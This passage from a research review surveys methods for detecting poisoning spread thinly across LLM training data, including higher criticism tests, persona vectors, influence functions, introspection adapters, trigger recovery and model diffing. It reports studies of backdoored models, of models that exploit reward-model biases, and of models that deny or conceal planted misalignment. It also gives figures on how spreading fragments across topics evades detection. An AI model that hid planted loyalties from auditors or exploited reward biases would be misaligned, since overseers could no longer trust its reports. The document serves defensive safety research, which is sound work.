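An auditor with a million test results could look for the largest one, or check whether slightly more are high than chance would produce. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the second idea with a story about a young psychologist who is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

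Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed this into a general test. Each of *n* tests gives a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing unusual is present. Let *F*(α) be the fraction of tests with a *p*-value of α or less. The higher criticism statistic is

HC = max √*n* (*F*(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α))

where the maximum is over all values of α up to some limit. It compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance, at whichever level of significance makes the excess most striking.

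Donoho and Jin also worked out when such a signal is detectable at all. They considered *n* independent, normally distributed test results, of which a fraction *n*^(−β) are shifted upward by √(2*r* ln *n*). As *n* grows, detection becomes reliable if *r* is above the following boundary and impossible if it is below:

- β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

Higher criticism works everywhere above this boundary, and using it doesn't require knowing how many results are shifted or by how much. Looking only for the largest result works equally well when shifted results are very rare (β of at least ¾), but less well when they are more common. If an attack shifts 500 of a million topics, the formulas give a smallest detectable shift of about 1.2 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.7 for the largest result. These figures are rough, because the boundary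 is exact only in the limit of very large *n*.

An attacker with few documents would benefit from spreading them over many topics. Suppose 250 fragments are spread over 100 of the million topics, each with 10,000 documents. Higher criticism needs a shift of about 2.1 in each poisoned topic. With an average of 2.5 fragments per topic, each fragment would have to score about 86 standard deviations above normal to produce that shift.

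The auditor could instead test each document separately. Suppose the scores of a billion clean documents follow a normal distribution, and 250 poisoned documents score four standard deviations higher on average. About one clean document and six poisoned ones would then score more than six standard deviations above the clean mean. The poison would clearly raise the number of documents with such high scores, even though it has no visible effect on the sum of all the scores.

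Scores for real web pages are unlikely to follow a normal distribution that closely, and spam or garbled text could easily fill the extreme tail. A harmless-looking fragment is also unlikely to score four standard deviations above the average. Each review favouring Alder is shifted by only one standard deviation, and a flip of an 80% coin is shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with a flip of a 70% coin.

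*The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (2021) cites work that uses higher criticism to compare tables of word frequencies and test authorship. Nobody appears to have published a test of the method on fragments of a latent fact in a pretraining corpus.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

These tests need a score that measures what a document might teach a model, and one way to get it is from a model's activations. Suppose that a vector *v* represents a persona, such as an evil character. Earlier work on persona vectors scored a training example by comparing its answer, *y*, with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt, *y*′:

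*v* · (*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′))

Here *x* is the prompt and *a* gives the model's activations. A high score means the training answer expresses the persona more than the model's own answer does, so training on it should push the model toward that persona. A version that leaves out the model's own answer takes less compute.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on fine-tuning data for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Half of each dataset was openly bad, such as unsafe medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples usually made the retrained model less evil or sycophantic. The scores were less reliable when the bad examples were on a very different subject from the test questions. When the bad examples were mistakes in school mathematics, for instance, the version that needs less computation sometimes failed completely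 to identify them.

The version that needs less compute did best on a real dataset of conversations, 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on all the data raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that the method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

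Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors built early in pretraining still work on the finished model. A developer could therefore build one after a little pretraining and use it to screen the rest of the corpus, but would still have to choose which personas to look for.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid choosing in advance what to look for. They studied Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, part of which consists of prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in the preferred answers.

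They also divided the examples into clusters by the subject of the answers and compared each cluster with the rest of the data. For a group of features *m* and a cluster *k*, they calculated

Δ = (average of *u* inside cluster *k*) − (average of *u* outside it)

where *u* measures how much more often the features in group *m* appear in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They kept only differences that had the same sign in two separate halves of the data. Testing clusters separately has the same advantage as adding up only the documents that mention Alder, because unrelated text contributes less noise.

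The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the preferences and compared its answers before and after training. Their predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed (*R*² = 0.9). A second method, which predicted how answers would change for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. The researchers attribute the weaker result partly to the rarity of some prompts, since prompt clusters often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

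These results are encouraging for detecting behaviour that nobody has named. Using the method, the researchers found that training on Dolci made models comply with some unsafe requests, and safety tests confirmed that the trained model refused fewer of them. They also found sycophantic answers about physics and a tendency to invent links to resources on sensitive subjects. But even 0.1% is a large share for a poison in pretraining, and ordinary web pages don't come with rejected alternatives. The researchers built a version for unpaired conversations, but they mainly tested the method's predictions on pairs.

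The researchers also planted traits, such as cheerfulness or mentioning goblins, in 5% of the examples at two stages of post-training. This experiment tested ways of suppressing a trait they had already identified, so it doesn't show that their method would have found the poison. Removing individual words or tokens worked less well for diffuse traits than for mentions of goblins.

A vector for a trait may also miss whatever makes a subtle poison work. Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce their planted likings by adding a steering vector to the model that wrote the training data. The resulting text expressed the liking openly but usually affected other models less than the subtler text they had produced by instructing the model, a result they found confusing. A screener that measured only the openly expressed liking might give the more dangerous dataset the lower score.

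### Looking for a trait without naming it

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, looked for a hidden preference by averaging gradients and activations over datasets of 30,000 number lists. Some lists came from a teacher model that had been steered with a vector to prefer an animal. The average gradient correlated with that vector, but the average activations did not. The gradient test worked only for steered teachers, and the researchers already knew which vector to compare the gradient with.

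Another approach does not require knowing the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, had one teacher with a hidden preference write several datasets for different tasks. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset separately and recorded the change in its weights. The skills it learned varied with the task, but the preference should have changed the weights in much the same way each time. They estimated the direction of the preference as

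*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and *S* measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Applying *S*⁻¹ reduces the influence of directions that vary a lot. When the researchers amplified the remaining direction, the model mentioned the preferred animal in answers to unrelated questions, and when they removed it, the preference weakened with almost no loss of skill.

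The method always returns some direction, so a person still has to amplify it and see whether anything suspicious appears. It also assumes that the trait affects every dataset, which is reasonable if one biased model wrote them all. But 250 fragments in a web corpus would be absent from most collections of pages. Even if each collection contained a few, the changes caused by ordinary text might hide their effect.

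### Influence functions

Data attribution starts from the other end, with something the trained model does, and estimates how much each training document contributed to it. The most direct way would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for every document in a web corpus is impossible. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

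Here *z* is a training document and *q* is the query, an example of the behaviour. *L* is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability, and ∇*L*(*z*) and ∇*L*(*q*) are its gradients on the document and the query. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on all the training data curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the other documents only weakly constrain the model's parameters. A high score means that training on the document should have made the queried behaviour more probable.

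The Hessian is far too large to calculate for a language model. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC approximates this part using two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, with about 34 million entries in total. EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how compressed gradients vary together. The simplest methods leave out the Hessian and just compare gradients.

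All of these methods still need a gradient for every document they score. Kowal and colleagues' influence functions took 1,161 seconds on 1,000 examples, excluding the time to calculate the inverse Hessian. A billion examples would take 37 years on the same hardware. Their faster method, based on activations, took 57 seconds on 1,000 examples and would take just under two years on a billion. They show that the activation scores roughly approximate a form of influence function, which helps explain why such a simple calculation can work.

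Influence functions also need a query. If a developer notices that a model favours Alder, the query can be an answer that recommends an Alder. Without that observation, the developer has no query gradient ∇*L*(*q*) to compare with the documents' gradients. A developer could try a list of suspected beneficiaries, reusing the documents' gradients each time, but a secret loyalty may appear only in situations that nobody has thought to test.

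### What attribution finds

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions identify the documents that taught a model something. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that showed a particular grammar rule or stated a particular fact. They kept the test questions that only the first models got right, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed data.

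To focus on the rule or fact itself, the test compared each sentence's influence on the right answer with its influence on a wrong one. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences showed the rule that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". The figure was 30% for the rule that a boy hurts "himself" and not "herself". For facts, it was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia.

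With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. Many of the grammatical examples were also only partly relevant. For instance, a sentence about a boy hurting his knee might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Returning such partial evidence makes attribution worse at finding sentences that state a fact, but could be useful for finding fragments of it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe concurrent work by Dai and colleagues on indirect evidence for 15 points of grammar. In that work, removing the most influential sentences that didn't directly show the rule reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

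Removing the sentences that state a fact may not remove the knowledge. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts its corpus supported. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of those facts, and every mention of some rarer names, the retrained model lost only 261 of the facts. Imperfect filtering and lucky guesses could explain some of the facts it retained.

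The formula is also approximate. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far. The effect of removing one document can depend heavily on random differences between training runs.

### When thousands of documents contribute equally

Suppose 5,000 fragments contribute equally to a model's belief that Station 14 is Shrewsbury. Each accounts for 0.02% of the effect, so even a perfect list of the top 100 would account for only 2%. An investigator who removed those 100 and retrained the model would probably see no difference.

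A real list would be worse. Suppose the influence scores of a billion clean documents are normally distributed and fragments score one standard deviation higher on average. The top 100 documents would all score more than about 5.2 standard deviations above the clean mean. There is about a 7% chance that any of the 5,000 fragments would be among them, so the investigator would probably find only irrelevant documents.

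Adding up the scores of a group of documents solves this problem if the investigator has the right group. To a first approximation, the influence of a group *G* is the sum of the influences of its documents:

*I*(*G*, *q*) = Σ *I*(*z*, *q*), over all *z* in *G*

For the 5,000 fragments, the sum would be 5,000 standard deviations above what clean documents would give, with noise of √5,000, or about 71. The shared name makes these documents easy to group. Without a name, an investigator could try grouping by website, author or date. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of where training data came from, which would help, but they consider data auditing significantly underdeveloped.

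Kowal and colleagues grouped examples by the features of a sparse autoencoder. For an answer about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the researchers looked for what had strengthened the model's evil direction, the top groups were about subjects such as slavery and conspiracy theories, and came mostly from the bad half of the data. Removing groups chosen this way also reduced the evil trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

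Sums can still mislead when documents are redundant or depend on each other. A model that has seen 5,000 reports of an 80% coin may be almost certain of the coin's bias. Removing one report, or even 4,000, hardly changes that certainty, so adding up the effects of removing single reports greatly underestimates the effect of removing them all. Measuring log odds instead of probability can reduce this problem, because independent evidence adds up in log odds, but it would not solve the problem of secret sharing.

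### Removing the flagged data and retraining

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to other questions misaligned. They ranked the examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model, averaging over 12 runs:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
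|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The ranking was clearly informative, but removing the highest-ranked examples did little to repair the model. The data was highly redundant, since training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 300, caused slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. Even training on only the least influential examples produced a misaligned model.

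In another test, half of the examples gave good advice. Influence scores ranked a bad example above a good one 92% of the time, while a classifier that looked for harmful content did so nearly 100% of the time. The classifier would therefore be better for finding openly bad advice, but a harmless-looking fragment contains no harmful content for it to detect. Scores from one model also worked less well for filtering another model's data, so a developer can't rely on a small model to find the documents that most affect a large one.

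Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested attribution on data with no readable hint of the trait. They trained models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on number sequences from teacher models that preferred a certain animal. Attribution worked well for some combinations of model and animal. For example, when the 3-billion-parameter model learned to prefer dogs, training on the highest-scoring 30% of sequences produced the full effect, and training on only the lowest-scoring ones reduced the preference below its original level. Attribution worked less well for elephants, and in the 7-billion-parameter model the sequence scores were almost useless for every animal except dogs.

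Scoring individual tokens was more reliable, perhaps because only a few tokens, scattered over many sequences, carried the signal. For the dog preference, the top 10% of tokens had as much effect as the whole dataset. Yet they included only 20% of the tokens on which teachers with different biases disagreed. Selecting tokens by this disagreement is simpler than attribution and usually worked better. However, it requires similar teachers with other preferences, which no defender has for an unknown attacker's web pages.

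Results also depend on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view of which data mattered. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, even two gradient-based methods agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 on most datasets.

None of these attribution experiments tested a latent fact or persona that a reader could recover only by combining documents. The bad advice was openly bad, and the number sequences, which come closest, contain nothing about the animal for a reader to piece together. Sindlinger and colleagues chose rules and facts because particular sentences were likely to teach them, although they found that interactions between sentences still mattered.

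Researchers could fill this gap with the data from *Connecting the Dots*. They could mix the distance statements about City 50337 into ordinary text, ask the trained model what people eat there, and check whether the statements had high influence scores for the answer, singly or as a group. The Mixture of Functions task, which has no names to group the training examples by, would be a harder and more relevant test.

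## Questioning and examining the trained model

A developer who can't find the fragments in the corpus can still examine the model trained on them, by questioning it or comparing it with an earlier version. Fine-tuned models in *Connecting the Dots* could often name the city that a codename stood for, so the ability that makes distributed poisoning possible might also help developers detect it.

### Models that describe their own habits

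In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues studied behavioural self-awareness, a model's ability to describe a habit it learned in training when the prompt contains no examples of it. They found that models trained to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky, and Wang and colleagues later reused this experiment. A model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Some models that took risks only after a trigger identified themselves as having a backdoor.

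Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that produces this self-awareness. They asked models whether they preferred risk or safety, how secure their code was, and which word they wanted the user to say. Their smallest LoRA changes one weight matrix in one layer. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it would train 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. They also replaced LoRA with a single steering vector, which they either extracted from LoRA's effect on the activations or trained directly. The table shows how often the models' answers matched what they had learned:

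| Task | Model | LoRA, all layers | LoRA, one layer | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 82% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Eliciting "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Eliciting "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

The one-layer results are for whichever layer worked best, and the paper's table has no figures for the untrained models. Even so, one vector clearly reproduces most of the effect. This suggests the model may not need to observe itself, because a vector that pushes it toward the concept of risk could affect both its choices and its description of them.

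These results concern habits that the training examples displayed. Anyone who read a few of the risky choices could have seen the pattern, so the results are only indirect evidence about a trait that must be pieced together from scattered examples.

### When descriptions and behaviour diverge

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then on correct versions of the same data. Before this training, the models rated their own misalignment near 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating rose to 0.62 after training on the wrong trivia answers, then fell to 0.14 after training on the correct ones. Across 15 models, those with higher ratings tended to be more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But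 correcting the trivia models reduced their measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43, so a developer who relied on the ratings would have overestimated how well the correction worked.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that self-report sometimes failed completely to reveal misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each version 150 times whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, yet they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions, respectively.

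The insecure-code model also usually disowned its harmful answers. Given a choice between its own answer and an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. A preliminary analysis found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model. Training can therefore change what a model does without much changing how it describes itself. Similarly, GPT-3.5 could use some hidden functions even though it defined them badly.

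Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model that admits to being misaligned may just be answering as a malicious assistant would. If so, whether questioning reveals a planted persona depends on how that character would answer. A model that has adopted a New Zealander's persona would probably mention New Zealand when asked where it is from, but one that has adopted an undercover agent's persona might deny having an employer, as such agents do.

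An ordinary model's self-reports contain little information specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how they would behave in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predictions and behaviour averaged only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them to predict the behaviour of capable AI agents in general worked just as well, at 0.28. The models seem to have drawn on general knowledge of AI assistants, which would not help a developer find a poison that makes one model unlike the others. However, Blandfort and Pawar planted no traits, and a strong planted trait may be easier for a model to report.

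### Training models to report

Developers can also train models to describe themselves better. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one LoRA adapter that made each copy describe its own behaviour. The adapter was then attached to models not used in its training. Without it, Qwen3 models of every size described their planted behaviour less than 10% of the time. With it, the rate was 37.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 77.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

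The researchers also tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours that were further trained not to confess them. An automated auditor using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. An outsider who posts text on the web cannot add this further training, so a model poisoned through web text might be easier to question.

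However, the adapter can reveal a model's behaviours without revealing the reason for them. One test model had learned 52 supposed biases of reward models and exploited them to get higher scores. With the adapter, it admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the goal behind them. A model loyal to Alder, the invented bicycle maker, might similarly admit to recommending Alder's bicycles without disclosing that loyalty.

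The adapter also produces false reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on seven hidden behaviours and one harmless control in Qwen3-14B. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers was right. The adapter succeeded on 39% of the questions on average, and 59% of all its answers described behaviours the model did not have.

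Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a separate adapter for each suspect model. It finds the direction that separates the model's activations on its fine-tuning data from those on ordinary prompts, then keeps that direction active while the model describes itself. This raised the success rate to 66% and cut false reports to 29%. The method needs the data that taught the behaviour, which makes it hard to apply to pretraining, because a direction averaged over a whole web corpus would mostly represent web text in general.

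One of the seven behaviours resembles a distributed persona. The fine-tuning data paired numbers with formerly German cities, such as Danzig (now Gdańsk in Poland), and contained no nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history. It never reported this habit without help. Of 500 answers, a judging model counted 37 that described the broad habit with the general adapter and 13 with the newer one. Independent raters who checked such broad reports across several behaviours agreed with only about 30% of them. As with the archaic bird names, a knowledgeable reader could have noticed something odd in a single training example.

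### Conditional behaviour

Questioning works less well when a behaviour depends on a condition. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to take risks after a trigger. The models did so almost perfectly on new examples, but they were worse than the original model at reporting a backdoor. In audits of models with planted preferences, direct questions also revealed much less when the preference depended on a cue.

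Naming the trigger is harder still. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested two backdoored models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, by asking them to guess their own triggers. The researchers scored each guess from 0 to 1 by how much it overlapped with the real trigger, and kept the best of up to 200 guesses. Both models scored 0. The researchers attribute this to the reversal curse, since the models were trained to go from trigger to behaviour, and naming the trigger requires the reverse. They report that adding reversed training examples had helped GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in Betley and colleagues' work, but it raised the two smaller models' scores to only 0.02 and 0.042.

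Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers tried it on the model, and the model earned more reward if the trigger brought out the bad behaviour. The ability to name the real trigger appeared suddenly, within a few training steps. The method could be a useful defence against a known kind of backdoor, but the developer has to know which behaviour to reward, and a developer looking for an unknown loyalty doesn't know that.

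### Asking about the right subject

A trait without a trigger may still appear only when a conversation is about a particular subject. For example, a model that has learned the location of Station 14 is unlikely to mention it until someone asks about the station.

Suppose a model favours Alder's bicycles, and one conversation in 10,000 is about choosing a bicycle. An auditor sampling conversations at random would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one about choosing a bicycle. An auditor who already suspects Alder can ask about bicycles every time. If the model picks an Alder over an equally good bicycle 60% of the time instead of 50%, about 210 comparisons are enough to detect the bias with a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing it.

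### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing compares two versions of a model, usually from before and after fine-tuning, to find what changed. It doesn't depend on the model describing itself, and it can work even on text unrelated to the planted behaviour.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the researchers averaged the change in activations that fine-tuning caused over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. They then looked for words related to this average change, and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. An automated investigator with these clues identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 test models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The clues also revealed a love of cats in a model fine-tuned only on number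 sequences.

When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of web text, the investigators could no longer reliably identify more than the general topic. Ordinary chatbot training left few or no traces.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the models' outputs instead. A model gives each possible next token *v* a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. For a text *x*, the method calculates

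Δ*ᵥ*(*x*) = (score of *v* after fine-tuning) − (score of *v* before)

It finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then counts which appear most often. At every mixture tested, including one with twice as much web text as fine-tuning data, this worked better than comparing activations. On the model with 52 biases, it found words related to at least a third of them, such as "chocolate" for a bias toward recipes containing it.

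The choice of text still mattered. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which pointed to a bias about answers in Spanish. A developer comparing models on English web pages might miss a behaviour that appears mainly in another language.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to find which features the two models share and which have changed. It isolated directions responsible for the planted behaviour in ten test models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. These models had also undergone narrow fine-tuning, so the result does not show how well the method would work on a model trained on a broad corpus with only a few relevant fragments.

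Poisoned documents would make up a far smaller share of pretraining data than the planted content did in the mixing experiments, where it was always at least a third of the data.

### No clean model before pretraining

A developer who suspects that the fine-tuning data was poisoned can compare the fine-tuned model with the one it started from. But pretraining starts from random weights, so the difference between those and the finished model includes everything the model has learned.

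A version saved partway through pretraining is a better comparison, but if the fragments are spread evenly through the corpus, the earlier version will already have trained on some of them. The later version will also have learned a lot from ordinary text since then. Another developer's model may have trained on the same poisoned pages and will differ in many other ways. Training a second model without the poison would give the right comparison, but the developer would have to pay for another pretraining run and know which documents to leave out.

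Methods that look for unplanned changes also depend on comparison with an earlier model. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters to report unintended safety changes in 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. They compared each model with the one it was fine-tuned from, so a trait already planted in that earlier model would not count as a change.

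Shenoy and colleagues came closest to testing a model without a clean predecessor. They started from two models that already had a planted behaviour and, for each, trained an adapter on further fine-tuned copies. The adapters were not trained to report the original behaviour, but with them the starting models described it in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 0% without an adapter. The rates were 22% and 26% when the behaviour was new to the model. Self-report can therefore be of some use without a clean model, although false reports were also most common when the adapters were applied to the starting model. The planted behaviours came from fine-tuning, and a trait learned from scattered fragments in pretraining may be harder to report.

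A developer who suspected the documents that mention Alder could copy the finished model and train the copy further on only those documents. This would make the comparison easier because the two models would differ only by narrow fine-tuning, where model diffing works well. Training a second copy on documents about a similar company would help separate the effect of the poison from that of ordinary writing about bicycles. The original model may already have learned most of what the Alder documents teach, in which case further training would change little. None of these studies tested the comparison on fragments of a latent fact.
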